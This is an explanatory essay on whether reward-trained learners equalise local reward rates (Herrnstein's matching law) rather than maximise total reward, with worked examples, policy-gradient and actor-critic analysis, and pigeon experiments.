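# Do Reinforcement-Trained AI Systems Equalise Local Reward Rates Instead of Maximising Total Reward?

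## Equal reward rates and the best allocation

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Engineers usually describe the aim as collecting as much reward as possible over time, but some learning rules only compare the rates at which each option has recently produced reward, and shift towards the option with the higher rate. If an option's reward rate falls the more the learner uses it, the learner can settle on a mix in which every option it still chooses has the same reward rate, even though another mix would produce more reward in total. Psychologists have documented this pattern in animals and people. The question is whether AI systems that learn from reward do the same.

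A tennis riddle shows how the two mixes can differ. In *Rational Choice Theory*, Herrnstein (1990) asked people to imagine an opponent at the net and a choice between a lob and a passing shot. A lob wins the point 90% of the time when it is a surprise and 10% of the time when the opponent fully expects it. A passing shot wins 40% of the time as a surprise and 30% when fully expected. The opponent's expectations follow the player's recent habits. A player who keeps switching to whichever shot has been working better settles at about two-thirds lobs, where each shot wins roughly 37% of points. The best mix is about 40% lobs, where a lob wins about 58% of the time, a passing shot wins about 34%, and the player wins roughly 44% of points overall. Almost everyone who heard the riddle proposed the switching strategy, and according to Herrnstein nobody noticed unprompted that it might lose them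 points.

### Terms

A learner's *allocation* is the share of its choices or time it gives each option. An option's *local reward rate* is the reward from that option divided by the choices or time spent on it. The *overall reward rate* is the total reward from all options divided by the total choices or time. *Matching* is an allocation in which every option the learner still chooses has the same local reward rate. In the tennis case, this means playing two-thirds lobs. *Maximising* means reaching the highest overall reward rate available. Papers on matching often use "return" for reward per choice, but in reinforcement learning *return* means cumulative reward over time.

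*Melioration* is the process of shifting choices towards whichever option has the higher local reward rate. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, describe it as a myopic tendency that ignores how present actions affect future utility. The process stops when the learner chooses only one option, or when all the options it still chooses have equal local reward rates. Both outcomes count as matching, so a learner that sticks to a single option matches trivially, even if that option is the worst one. Melioration narrows the possible outcomes because it moves a learner off a bad option as soon as the learner samples a better one.

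Matching and maximising can differ because of an *internality*, an effect of a learner's present choices on its own later payoffs. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) modelled the word on "externality", the economist's term for a side effect on other people. *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, their paper, gives the example of a diner with free caviar and free hamburger. The diner enjoys caviar less after eating a lot of it recently, but always enjoys hamburger the same amount. A maximising diner rations the caviar so that each helping stays better than a hamburger. A meliorating diner eats caviar until it is no better than hamburger, and so loses the extra enjoyment that rationing would have preserved.

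Herrnstein and colleagues describe both diners with one equation, in which a weight μ multiplies the internality. A diner with μ = 1 counts the future loss in full and maximises, while one with μ = 0 ignores it and meliorates. They allow for μ above zero, since people do fast before a good dinner and avoid drugs for fear of addiction. A low μ can come from not knowing about the effect, not knowing what to do about it, or caring too little about later consequences.

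To the learner, an internality appears as *confounded feedback*, meaning reward that follows one choice but partly reflects earlier choices the learner does not account for. The tennis player who loses a point on a lob blames that lob, although the twenty lobs before it were much of the reason. The problem is worst when nobody chooses the overall allocation directly and it results from many separate choices. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, call this distributed choice, and their examples include how much to exercise, save or work. Their theory implies that such choices can be predictably suboptimal by the person's own preferences.

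### The matching law and its schedules

Two kinds of reward schedule recur in the animal experiments. A *variable-ratio* schedule gives a reward after an unpredictable number of responses. A *variable-interval* schedule makes a reward available after an unpredictable time, and it stays available until the next response. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* sets out idealised versions of both. Its ratio schedule rewards each response with a fixed probability q. Its interval schedule makes a reward available with a fixed probability r in each second, so the average wait is 1/r seconds. Extra responses earn proportionally more reward on a ratio schedule, but soon add almost nothing on an interval schedule, where an option that the animal has neglected for a while probably has a reward waiting.

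Herrnstein (1961), in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*, gave three pigeons two keys to peck, each on its own variable-interval schedule. The richest contrast set a key that paid every 1.5 minutes on average beside a key that never paid; in the most even condition both keys paid every three minutes. The combined average stayed at one reward per 1.5 minutes throughout. Herrnstein ran each condition for many sessions and analysed the last five. Each bird's share of pecks on a key came within about 8% of that key's share of the rewards. With N₁ and N₂ for the responses to each key and I₁ and I₂ for the rewards obtained from each, this is the *matching law*:

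N₁ / (N₁ + N₂) = I₁ / (I₁ + I₂)

Rearranged, it becomes I₁/N₁ = I₂/N₂, so the law and the equality of local reward rates are the same statement.

The close fit depended on a *changeover delay*, a period of 1.5 seconds after every switch between keys when the apparatus withheld reward. Without the delay, two birds that got about 66% of their rewards from one key gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks. Psychologists call this *undermatching*, and *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* reports it as a common finding in most studies. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* (Kubanek and Snyder, 2015) points out that generalised versions of the law can fit such deviations by adding adjustable parameters.

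The law also does not specify a mechanism. In 1961, Herrnstein suggested that a pigeon pecks at each key in proportion to that key's own rate of reward, independently of the other key. His result is also consistent with pigeons maximising total reward. On paired variable-interval schedules, visiting the poorer key now and then increases total reward, and Kubanek and Snyder describe matching there as optimal or nearly so. *The active time model of concurrent choice* goes further and states that matching gives the highest overall reward rate on such a pair.

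When a ratio schedule replaces one of the interval schedules, the allocation that equalises local reward rates is no longer the best one. Suppose the ratio schedule pays two rewards per minute of work, the interval schedule sets up one reward per minute, and, for simplicity, brief visits collect everything the interval schedule sets up. An animal that spends a share t of its time on the interval side earns 1/t rewards per minute there and two per minute on the ratio side. The local rates are equal at t = 1/2, where the animal earns two rewards per minute overall. It would earn close to three if it worked on the ratio side and made only brief visits to the interval side.

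With two ratio schedules, melioration and maximisation don't conflict. Each option's payoff per response is fixed, whatever the animal did before, so melioration leads the animal to settle on the better option, which also maximises its total reward. Herrnstein and colleagues conclude more generally that melioration and maximisation predict the same behaviour where no internality matters. Success on tasks with fixed payoffs is therefore not evidence for either.

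When reward probabilities are fixed, people also confuse the matching law with *probability matching*, which is choosing each option in proportion to its probability of reward. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard case of two buttons that deliver a reward on 70% and 30% of trials. Somebody who presses them 70% and 30% of the time collects a reward on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of trials, compared with 70% for somebody who presses only the better button. Probability matching violates the matching law here, since the law requires equal local reward rates and the two buttons still have rates of 0.7 and 0.3.

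### A worked example

In *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, Sakai and Fukai (2008) devised a task small enough to solve by hand. A learner repeatedly picks option 1 or option 2 and receives a reward of one or zero. The probability of reward, gᵢⱼ, depends on the present choice i and the previous choice j. Option 1 is never rewarded right after itself (g₁₁ = 0) and always rewarded right after option 2 (g₁₂ = 1). Option 2 is rewarded less often after option 1 (g₂₁ = 0.2) than after itself (g₂₂ = 0.4).

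Suppose the learner picks option 1 with a fixed probability p, regardless of what it did last. The previous choice was then option 1 with probability p, so the local reward rates are

- option 1: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p
- option 2: 0.2 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 − 0.2p

Weighting each local rate by its option's share of choices gives an overall reward rate of 0.4 + 0.4p − 0.8p². The local rates are equal at p = 0.75, but the overall rate peaks at p = 0.25.

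| Way of choosing | Local rate, option 1 | Local rate, option 2 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.25 (best fixed p) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| p = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| p = 0.75 (matching) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Strict alternation | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The matching point is a poor allocation. A learner that chooses by coin flip earns 0.40, as does one that never chooses option 1. Yet melioration leads to the matching point from any mix of the two options, because option 1 has the higher local rate whenever p is below 0.75.

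The internality accounts for the whole gap. Choosing option 1 now lowers the chance of reward on the next trial by 1 if the next choice is option 1 and by 0.2 if it is option 2. At p = 0.25 the expected loss is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, which cancels option 1's immediate advantage of 0.75 − 0.35. At p = 0.75 option 1 has no immediate advantage, but each choice of it still lowers the expected reward on the next trial by 0.8. A learner that gave this future loss half weight (μ = 0.5) would settle at p ≈ 0.42 and earn about 0.43 per trial, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.75 and the maximum of 0.45.

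Strict alternation beats every fixed p because it collects the certain reward from option 1 on every second trial, for an average of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. It chooses each option half the time, as the coin-flipper does, but earns 50% more because the order of choices also affects reward in this task.

### Policies, states and discounting

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action, and *reward* is the number received after it. The *state representation* is the information about the past on which the policy's choices may depend. In Sakai and Fukai's task, a policy without any state can only set p and earn at most 0.45. A policy whose state is the previous choice can alternate and earn 0.6, the most any policy can earn in this task. Learners also differ in how much weight they give to future rewards. Under *discounting*, a reward k steps ahead is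 multiplied by γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1. Other methods aim to maximise average reward per step, which is the overall reward rate. *Myopic training* credits an action only with its immediate reward. More generally, a rule's *credit horizon* is how far back it credits past actions for a present reward. In this example, a horizon of one step is enough to reveal the internality. Sakai and Fukai prove that rules which seek the most reward but ignore such effects settle at matching.

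### What a convincing test needs

An experiment must meet three conditions to distinguish a learner that matches from one that maximises. The task must contain an internality, since with fixed payoffs both kinds of learner pick the same option. The experimenter must know where the matching and maximising points lie, and the points must differ by more than the noise in the learner's choices. Training must last long enough for the learner to reach a resting point.

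Even when past choices affect an option's current reward rate (an internality), the allocation that equalises reward rates can nearly coincide with the one that maximises total reward. This happens on paired variable-interval schedules, where a key becomes more likely to give a reward the longer it is left alone. The maximising allocation also depends on what the learner can remember. In Sakai and Fukai's task, 0.45 is the best possible score for a policy without memory, but well below the best for a policy that can use its previous choice.

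Training time is the easiest condition to neglect. A learner that starts out choosing evenly in this task earns 0.40 at first, whether it later moves down to p = 0.25 or up to p = 0.75, so an early measurement cannot distinguish the two. If the learner meliorates, its reward falls as training continues. A low score alone is not evidence of matching, because the learner may have learned nothing. A learner that chooses by coin flip earns less than the best fixed policy, but it is not matching, because its local rates are unequal, at 0.50 and 0.30.

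## Which learning rules stop at equal reward rates

In the worked example, melioration led the learner from every mix of the two options to the matching point, where it earned 0.25 per trial instead of 0.45. Melioration is a psychologist's description of behaviour, and AI engineers rarely write a rule in that form. Most of their rules estimate how expected reward would change if the policy changed a little, and then move the policy in the direction estimated to increase reward. Sakai and Fukai proved that some of these rules stop at matching instead of maximising reward, because their estimate leaves out one of the two ways a change of policy affects reward.

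### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a learner's choices depend on adjustable numbers w₁, w₂ and so on, such as the connection strengths in a neural network. These parameters determine pₐ, the probability of choosing option a. Let Rₐ be the local reward rate of option a and R̄ the overall reward rate. Then, with Σₐ meaning a sum over all the options,

R̄ = Σₐ pₐRₐ

The *gradient* of R̄ is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. By the product rule of calculus, each slope has two parts:

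∂R̄/∂wⱼ = Σₐ Rₐ(∂pₐ/∂wⱼ) + Σₐ pₐ(∂Rₐ/∂wⱼ)

The first sum, the *direct term*, covers the change in how often the learner picks each option, with every option's reward rate held constant. The second sum, the *indirect term*, covers the change in the reward rates. For the tennis player who considers hitting more lobs, the direct term compares the present success rates of lobs and passing shots, and the indirect term is the drop in the success rate of later lobs as they become less surprising. If the payoffs are fixed, the indirect term is zero.

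At a maximum the two terms add up to zero. Sakai and Fukai asked where a learner comes to rest if it follows only the direct term. At such a point, Σₐ Rₐ(∂pₐ/∂wⱼ) = 0 for every parameter, so no small change in the parameters alters Σₐ Rₐpₐ if the Rₐ are held fixed. For any two options a and b that the learner still uses, moving a tiny probability ε from b to a keeps the total probability at one and changes the sum by ε(Rₐ − R_b). This change must be zero, so Rₐ = R_b for every pair of options in use, which is the matching law. Conversely, if all the local rates are equal, shifting probability between options doesn't change the sum, so the direct term is zero.

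The proof does not depend on the reward schedule or on how the learner reaches the resting point. It therefore covers both melioration, which compares local rates explicitly, and rules that never calculate them.

Herrnstein and colleagues had already made the same cut from the side of economics. They obtain the meliorator's stopping condition by deleting one term from the maximiser's, and their weight μ multiplies that term. For two options, where p is the probability of option 1, the condition in the present notation is

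(R₁ − R₂) + μ × [p(dR₁/dp) + (1 − p)(dR₂/dp)] = 0

In the running example, the first bracket equals 0.6 − 0.8p and the second equals −(0.2 + 0.8p). The condition holds at the matching point, p = 0.75, when μ = 0, and at the best fixed mix, p = 0.25, when μ = 1.

For people, μ describes behaviour but not its cause. In a learning algorithm, we can identify the component that plays the role of μ. In the simplest case, it is a single number that the programmer sets.

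### REINFORCE and the memory of past choices

In *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum*, a note for an MIT neuroscience course, Seung (2004) found that number in REINFORCE, a family of rules for adjusting a policy directly from reward. A REINFORCE learner chooses at random according to its current probabilities and has no model of how reward depends on its choices. It keeps a record of its recent choices and makes them more probable whenever a reward arrives.

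With two options, the learner adjusts the log odds q = ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value while p stays between zero and one. Each trial goes as follows.

1. The learner picks option 1 with probability p.
2. It computes the *eligibility* e of that choice, which is 1 − p for option 1 and −p for option 2. At p = 0.75, a choice of option 1 scores 0.25 and a choice of option 2 scores −0.75. The rarer choice leaves the larger mark, and the average over many trials is zero.
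3. It updates the *eligibility trace* ê, a fading memory of past eligibilities, by the formula êₜ = βêₜ₋₁ + eₜ. The decay factor β lies between zero and one, so a choice made k trials ago counts with weight βᵏ.
4. It receives the reward r and changes q by ηrê, where η is a small learning rate.

Seung explains the logic with a variant that gives equal weight to a set number of recent trials and none to older ones. The trace is then proportional to f − p, where f is the fraction of those trials on which the learner picked option 1. As a result, p rises if rewards tend to arrive when f is above p, and falls if they tend to arrive when f is below p. The learner's random fluctuations thus serve as small experiments on its allocation, and how much it can learn from them depends on how far back the trace reaches.

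At β = 0 the trace holds only the present choice. Option 1 comes up with probability p and changes q by η(1 − p)R₁ on average. Option 2 comes up with probability 1 − p and changes it by −ηpR₂. Together,

average change in q = ηp(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

The learner stops changing p when R₁ = R₂, so it matches. In the running example, a learner that starts at p = 0.5 moves up to p = 0.75, and its reward falls on the way. Each reward counts for or against only the choice just before it, so the fall is not counted against the earlier choices that caused it.

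For β above zero, let Dₖ be the difference in present reward between having chosen option 1 and having chosen option 2, k trials ago. When the learner makes each choice independently of the last, the average change in q is

ηp(1 − p)(D₀ + βD₁ + β²D₂ + …)

The direct term is D₀ = R₁ − R₂, and the indirect term is D₁ + D₂ + …. As β approaches one, the bracket approaches the full slope of the overall reward rate, and the learner maximises that rate.

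In the running example the reward depends on the present choice and the one before, so D₂ and everything after it is zero. D₁ equals −(0.2 + 0.8p), the whole of the indirect term. β therefore multiplies exactly what μ multiplies, and setting the bracket to zero gives

p = (0.6 − 0.2β) / (0.8(1 + β))

The values below are arithmetic on Sakai and Fukai's published payoffs.

| Decay factor β | Resting point p | Overall reward rate |
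|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.583 | 0.361 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.428 |
| 0.9 | 0.276 | 0.449 |
| approaching 1 | 0.250 | 0.450 |

A trace with β = 0.2 closes more than half of the reward gap between matching and maximising, and β = 0.5 closes almost nine-tenths, because the reward curve is nearly flat around its peak.

Seung showed that a learner whose trace covers only the present and previous trials, at equal weight, does not stop at matching. He left open how its resting point differs. In this task, such a trace captures D₀ and D₁ in full, so the learner stops at p = 0.25 and maximises reward.

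A single β can replace μ here only because the internality lasts one trial. If the effect of a choice is spread evenly over the next ten trials, a learner with β = 0.5 counts only about 10% of it, and one with β = 0.9 counts about 59%. If the whole effect arrives fifty trials later, a learner with β = 0.9 counts about 0.5% of it. The same learner can therefore be close to a maximiser in one task and close to a meliorator in another, depending on how long its choices take to affect its rewards.

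### The price of a longer trace

A longer trace brings the learner nearer to the maximum, but it also adds noise, because it credits every reward to many past choices, most of which had nothing to do with it. For independent choices, the variance of the trace is p(1 − p)/(1 − β²), which is about five times as large at β = 0.9 as at β = 0, and about fifty times as large at β = 0.99. The updates become more erratic as this variance grows.

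Baxter and Bartlett worked this out for a general algorithm that uses the same trace, and Seung relies on their proof. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011 online edition) shows that the algorithm's average estimate tends to the true gradient of the average reward as β tends to one. The estimate is already close once 1/(1 − β) exceeds the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which the state of the process no longer depends on where it started. Raising β reduces the bias but increases the variance, which grows with 1/(1 − β). The companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011 online edition), adds that β can be small without doing much harm in problems that mix quickly, and the running example is such a problem.

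*Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025 online edition), a conference version of the work, gives a number of steps that is enough to guarantee a given accuracy in the learner's estimate. This number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β)², so raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by 25. A learner may need fewer steps than this, but the number it needs should still rise with β.

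Seung uses this trade-off to argue that matching is sensible for an animal with limited time in a changing world. A short trace gives a biased estimate with little noise, so a learner with a short trace improves faster at first but settles on a worse policy. If the payoffs change before it settles, the worse final policy may never matter. A learner with a long trace would still be averaging out noise when the payoffs changed.

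The defence also depends on matching losing little reward compared with the best behaviour, which is often the case. An earlier paper by Sakai and Fukai, *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008), constructed variations of the variable-interval schedule in which matching is suboptimal, yet found that it earns about as much as the best behaviour in many practical situations. *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* notes that a fixed sequence of visits is optimal on a pair of ordinary variable-interval schedules, but that the best random policy is to make each choice by flipping a coin weighted according to the matching law.

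None of this rescues matching in the running example, where faster convergence only brings the loss sooner.

### The covariance rule

REINFORCE with β = 0 belongs to a wider family that Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, identified while looking for a neural explanation of matching. They supposed that a connection between neurons changes in strength according to the *covariance* between reward and neural activity. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time. One such rule changes a connection's strength W on each trial by

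ΔW = φ(r − R̄)N

where φ is a learning rate, N is the activity of a neuron involved in the decision, and R̄ is the average reward so far. If the neuron tends to be more active than usual on trials that pay more than usual, the connection grows.

Loewenstein and Seung proved that such rules generically lead to matching. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* contains a short derivation for two options. It assumes that reward depends on neural activity only through the action that the activity produces. The covariance between reward and activity then works out as

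p × (mean activity on option 1 trials − overall mean activity) × (R₁ − R₂)

If the activity affects the choice, the middle factor isn't zero, so the covariance can vanish only when R₁ = R₂. This holds whatever the details of the network or the properties of its neurons. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, a paper on fruit flies, gives the intuition that matching is the only behaviour under which each option yields, on average, exactly the reward the animal expects, which leaves no surprise to change the connections.

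The same derivation describes the route to the resting point. When learning is slow, the average behaviour of a covariance learner follows the *replicator equation* from evolutionary game theory:

dpₐ/dt = ηpₐ(Rₐ − R̄)

An option's share of choices rises while its reward rate is above the average and falls while it is below. This is melioration with a specified speed. The network's architecture affects η, which may also vary with the choice probabilities, but the direction of change stays the same as long as η is positive.

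The rule requires an accurate average, which a real synapse may not have. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, examined what happens when the subtraction is slightly wrong. A synapse that subtracts only 90% of the mean grows steadily and without limit, so Loewenstein added a decay that keeps the strengths within bounds. The strengths still end up far from their ideal values, but the choices shift only slightly towards an even split, which is the undermatching that experimenters usually report. Subtracting too much also produces undermatching. Loewenstein notes that other models predict undermatching too, so finding it in an experiment doesn't confirm this one.

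Loewenstein and Seung's theorem has a counterpart for maximising. A learning rule generically maximises total reward if it sums the covariances between reward and all past neural activity, instead of using only the covariance with present activity. The sum serves the same purpose as Seung's long eligibility trace.

### Actor-critic learning and the discount factor

*Actor-critic* learning, a standard method in engineering, has two components. The critic estimates how much reward to expect. The actor holds a preference for each option, and raises its preference for the option it just chose if the reward was above the critic's estimate, or lowers it if the reward was below. In the simplest version in Sakai and Fukai, the critic tracks the average reward u, and the preference for the chosen option changes in proportion to r − u, where r is the reward just received.

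Once u has settled at R̄, the average change in the preference for option a is proportional to pₐ(Rₐ − R̄), which is the covariance between reward and the choice of a. REINFORCE with β = 0 produces the same average change. The critic removes noise from the updates without changing where learning settles, so this actor-critic learner also stops at equal reward rates.

Most engineers would expect a discount factor close to one to cure the problem, since it makes the learner value future rewards almost as much as present ones. Whether it does depends on how the learner estimates the future. In *one-step bootstrapping*, the critic looks at one real reward and substitutes its own estimate V for everything after that. The error that trains the actor is

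δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

A learner without any state representation has only one state, so both values are the same number V. The critic settles where the average error is zero, at V = R̄/(1 − γ). Substituting this gives

δ = r − (1 − γ)V = r − R̄

The discount factor cancels out of the error. At the matching point of the running example, where R̄ = 0.25, a learner with γ = 0.99 has a baseline V of 25, and a rewarded trial produces an error of 1 + 24.75 − 25 = 0.75. With γ = 0, V is 0.25 and the error is still 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The actor therefore stops where R₁ = R₂ with either discount factor.

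The formula includes future reward, but that term is the same whichever option the learner picks, so it can't favour one over the other. Of the causes that Herrnstein and colleagues gave for a low μ, only ignorance applies to a learner with one state and γ = 0.99, because it gives future reward a high weight but can't detect that its choices affect that reward.

A learner can get that information by waiting for the real rewards. If it credits each choice with the rewards that actually follow, and multiplies a reward k steps later by γᵏ, then γ takes the place of β and the table of resting points applies unchanged. Many actor-critic programs use an intermediate method. They add up the errors δ over a run of later steps and shrink each one by a further factor λ per step, so an effect k steps later gets the weight (γλ)ᵏ. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weight one step later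 is 0.94, and the learner in the running example would stop at p ≈ 0.27 and lose almost no reward. But if the effect arrived fifty steps later, its weight would be below 5%.

The practical worry is that some effects of a policy on its own payoffs take longer than the credit horizon to appear, and the state doesn't record them in the meantime.

### What an adequate state representation changes

Sakai and Fukai extended their proof to learners whose policy depends on a state. They call a definition of the state correct if, once the present state and action are known, knowing the rest of the history does not change the probabilities of the next reward and the next state.

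If the state is correct, the task alone determines the consequences of an action in that state. The learner's habits no longer affect them, because any effect those habits had on the situation is already part of the state. The terms that a matching learner leaves out are then zero, so the matching and maximising conditions are the same, although a learner can still get stuck at a local optimum.

The matching condition now requires all the actions in use in each state to have the same long-run value, which counts the present reward and all later rewards relative to the average. In the running example, the correct state is the previous choice, and the best policy alternates between the options. After option 1, choosing option 2 has a long-run value 0.6 higher than repeating option 1. After option 2, choosing option 1 is better by 0.2. The learner therefore uses one action in each state, and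 changing either would lower the long-run value.

In the running example, a learner that knows its previous choice will alternate even if it maximises only the immediate reward, because option 2 pays more after option 1 (0.2 against 0) and option 1 pays more after option 2 (1 against 0.4). An invented task separates the effect of the state from that of the discount factor. Option 1 always pays 0.1 more than option 2 immediately, but each choice of option 1 lowers the next reward by 0.6. Options 1 and 2 therefore pay 0.3 and 0.2 after option 1, and 0.9 and 0.8 after option 2. Always choosing option 2 earns 0.8 per choice, while always choosing option 1 earns 0.3.

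| Actor-critic learner with one-step bootstrapping | γ = 0 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No state | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Previous choice as state | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Knowing the previous choice doesn't help a learner that looks only at the present reward, because option 1 pays more in both states. A high discount factor doesn't help a learner without a state, for the reason given above. A learner that has the previous choice as its state and a discount factor γ above 1/6 can solve the task. Its critic can learn that the state after option 2 is worth more than the state after option 1, and this difference outweighs the extra 0.1 from option 1. An eligibility trace with β above 1/6 solves the task without a state.

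This invented task is a prisoner's dilemma that one learner plays against itself over time. Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung (2009) analyse matching in these terms in *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game*. They treat a chooser as a series of selves, one for each moment, and assume that each self does not know the state of the world and gives no weight to the future. The game between the selves then has at least one Nash equilibrium that satisfies the matching law. In a Nash equilibrium, no single self would gain by changing its choice. This one generally leaves the selves worse off than they could be, like two prisoners who both defect.

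The definition of matching includes any learner that always chooses the same option. Loewenstein and colleagues show that some behaviours satisfy the matching law without being equilibria, and they expect that experimenters won't observe these in animals or people. In the running example, always choosing option 2 counts as matching, but switching to option 1 even once would be certain to earn a reward. A learner that still explores will drift away from that behaviour.

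Loewenstein and colleagues don't mean the blind, short-sighted selves literally. People and animals remember their choices and care about later rewards, but may fail to connect the two. Sakai and Fukai similarly suggest that matching is so common across species and tasks because an animal has countless combinations of past sights, choices and rewards that might matter, and little information about which ones do.

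### Why stateless Q-learning misses the matching point

*Q-learning* is a widely used alternative to the rules above. It estimates a value for each action and derives its choices from the values. Without states, the estimate for each option settles at its local reward rate. A common way of turning estimates into choices is the *softmax* formula, which for two options comes to

ln(p/(1 − p)) = κ(R₁ − R₂)

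The number κ sets how strongly the learner favours the option with the higher estimate. At κ = 0 it chooses each option with equal probability, and as κ grows it comes closer to always choosing the favoured one.

If the local reward rates were equal, the right-hand side of this formula would be zero and p would be 0.5. But in the running example the rates are unequal at p = 0.5, so the learner cannot settle at matching. Sakai and Fukai therefore class Q-learning as a rule that doesn't match. A Q-learner needs a lasting difference in reward rates to sustain any preference, whereas REINFORCE and the actor-critic keep adjusting their preferences as long as one option has a higher rate.

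Even so, the Q-learner is not a maximiser. Solving the equation with the running example's payoffs gives p ≈ 0.61 and a reward of about 0.35 at κ = 4, the value Sakai and Fukai used by default. At κ = 16 the solution is p ≈ 0.69, and as κ grows further it approaches 0.75, the matching point. These values describe average behaviour under slow learning. With very sharp choice, an unlucky run can leave the learner stuck on one option, because it stops sampling the other and never corrects its estimate. Like the other rules, the Q-learner leaves out the indirect effect. It earns more than a matching learner here only because the randomness in its choices pulls it back towards an even split, where reward happens to be higher. If the best allocation lay on the other side of the matching point from the even split, the same pull would reduce its reward.

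A higher discount factor doesn't change a stateless Q-learner's choices either, because it adds the same constant to both estimates and the softmax formula depends only on their difference. With a correct state, the estimates can include each action's effect on later rewards, which removes the obstacle.

Policy-gradient learners can also stop at unequal reward rates. Engineers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the learner for keeping its policy random so that it continues to explore. If the bonus has weight T, a stateless learner that follows the direct term comes to rest where R₁ − R₂ = T ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the Q-learner's equation with κ = 1/T. Such a learner would have unequal local rates at rest, and an experimenter who tested only for exact matching could wrongly conclude that it had taken the internality into account.

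### What the proofs assume

Sakai and Fukai's proof assumes that choices come at discrete steps, from a fixed and finite set of options, and that each choice produces a single number as reward. The number of states must also be finite. The parameters must be able to produce any pattern of choice probabilities and to shift it in any direction, which takes at least l(n − 1) parameters for l states and n options.

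A learner with one state can easily meet these conditions, and making its neural network larger or deeper does not by itself prevent this. Loewenstein points out that a network with many connections can produce the same choice probabilities with many combinations of connection strengths, and every combination that produces matching is a resting point of the covariance rule.

The last condition is much harder to meet with many states. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can receive 1.25 × 10¹⁴ different contexts of three fragments, which is more than the number of parameters in any published network. The model uses the same parameters across contexts, so it cannot adjust its choices in one without affecting others. When such a network stops changing, the direct term is zero only along the directions in which the network can move. The reward rates would then balance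 in some average sense across contexts, but could remain unequal within each one. Sakai and Fukai's theorem doesn't determine how unequal they would be, and it gives no reason to expect the imbalance to favour maximising.

The theorem describes a learner at a steady state but does not guarantee that the learner will converge to one. The covariance and replicator results approximate the learner's average behaviour, and the approximation improves as the learning rate falls. Baxter and Bartlett's result concerns a gradient estimate for a fixed policy, but the policy changes throughout training. Engineers also stop training after a set number of steps, whether or not the policy has stopped changing.

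We can use the mathematics to make a prediction about a particular deep learning system only if we know how long the system's choices take to affect its own payoffs, how far back its training rule assigns credit, and whether its inputs reveal the effects of its earlier choices. If the effects arrive too late for the training rule to assign credit and the inputs don't reveal them, the training signal favours whichever option has the higher local reward rate. Experiments are needed to show whether the system then settles anywhere near equal rates.

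## Experiments with animals and people

Most of the evidence that matching can reduce a learner's total reward comes from experiments with pigeons and rats. These experiments usually offer the animal a choice between a variable-interval schedule and a variable-ratio schedule, because on this pair the allocation that equalises local reward rates is far from the one that maximises total reward. Experiments with people came later and used games played for money.

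### Interval against ratio schedules

To get the most reward from this pair of schedules, an animal should work mainly on the ratio side and visit the interval side only briefly. A meliorating animal goes back to the interval side too often, because a visit after an absence tends to be well rewarded.

Herrnstein and Heyman (1979), in *Is matching compatible with reinforcement maximization on concurrent variable interval variable ratio?*, gave four pigeons a choice between a variable-interval key and a variable-ratio key, and the birds came close to matching. Their time allocation departed from matching in favour of the interval key, while their pecks departed in favour of the ratio key, because the birds pecked faster there even when they preferred the interval key overall. Neither measure showed the strong preference for the ratio key that maximising requires.

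Herrnstein and colleagues counted about half a dozen experiments of this kind with rats and pigeons, and estimated that the animals may lose between a quarter and a third of the available rewards. That agrees with the simplified example earlier, in which matching lost close to a third.

However, the schedules themselves produce part of the match. On a ratio key, an animal that pecks more also gets more rewards, so its share of rewards tends to follow its share of pecks whatever its reasons for pecking. *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* reports a computer simulation of animals with different preferences on this pair of schedules, and every preference it included produced matching. A close match is therefore weak evidence that the birds were comparing local rates. The birds also favoured the ratio key far less than maximising would require,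 which is better evidence against maximising.

The birds may also have valued rest. A ratio key rewards steady pecking, while an interval key gives almost as much food for slow pecking as for fast pecking, which leaves time to rest. Green, Rachlin and Hanson (1983), in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, objected that the value of this leisure had partly offset the value of the food in earlier tests. A bird that preferred some rest to a little more food could have been maximising the combined value of both.

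Green and colleagues therefore replaced the interval schedule with a second ratio schedule. Pecks on the ordinary ratio key advanced the counters for both keys, so rewards still accumulated on the second key while the bird was away from it, but through pecking instead of the passage of time. In an invented example, one peck in 20 on the ordinary key is rewarded, and one peck in 40 on either key sets up a reward on the second key. If occasional visits to the second key are enough to collect every reward set up there, the local rates are equal when the bird divides its pecks evenly, and it earns one reward per 20 pecks. A bird that pecked almost entirely on the ordinary key would earn nearly one per 13.

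Under this procedure the pigeons used the interval-like key too much to maximise total reward, but too little to reach the melioration point. Heyman and Herrnstein (1986), in *More on concurrent interval-ratio schedules*, instead equalised the effort that an interval and a ratio key required and still found matching, so leisure can't explain the whole effect. But the result from Green and colleagues suggests that pigeons give some weight to the internality. Psychologists still disputed the reason for the difference a decade later.

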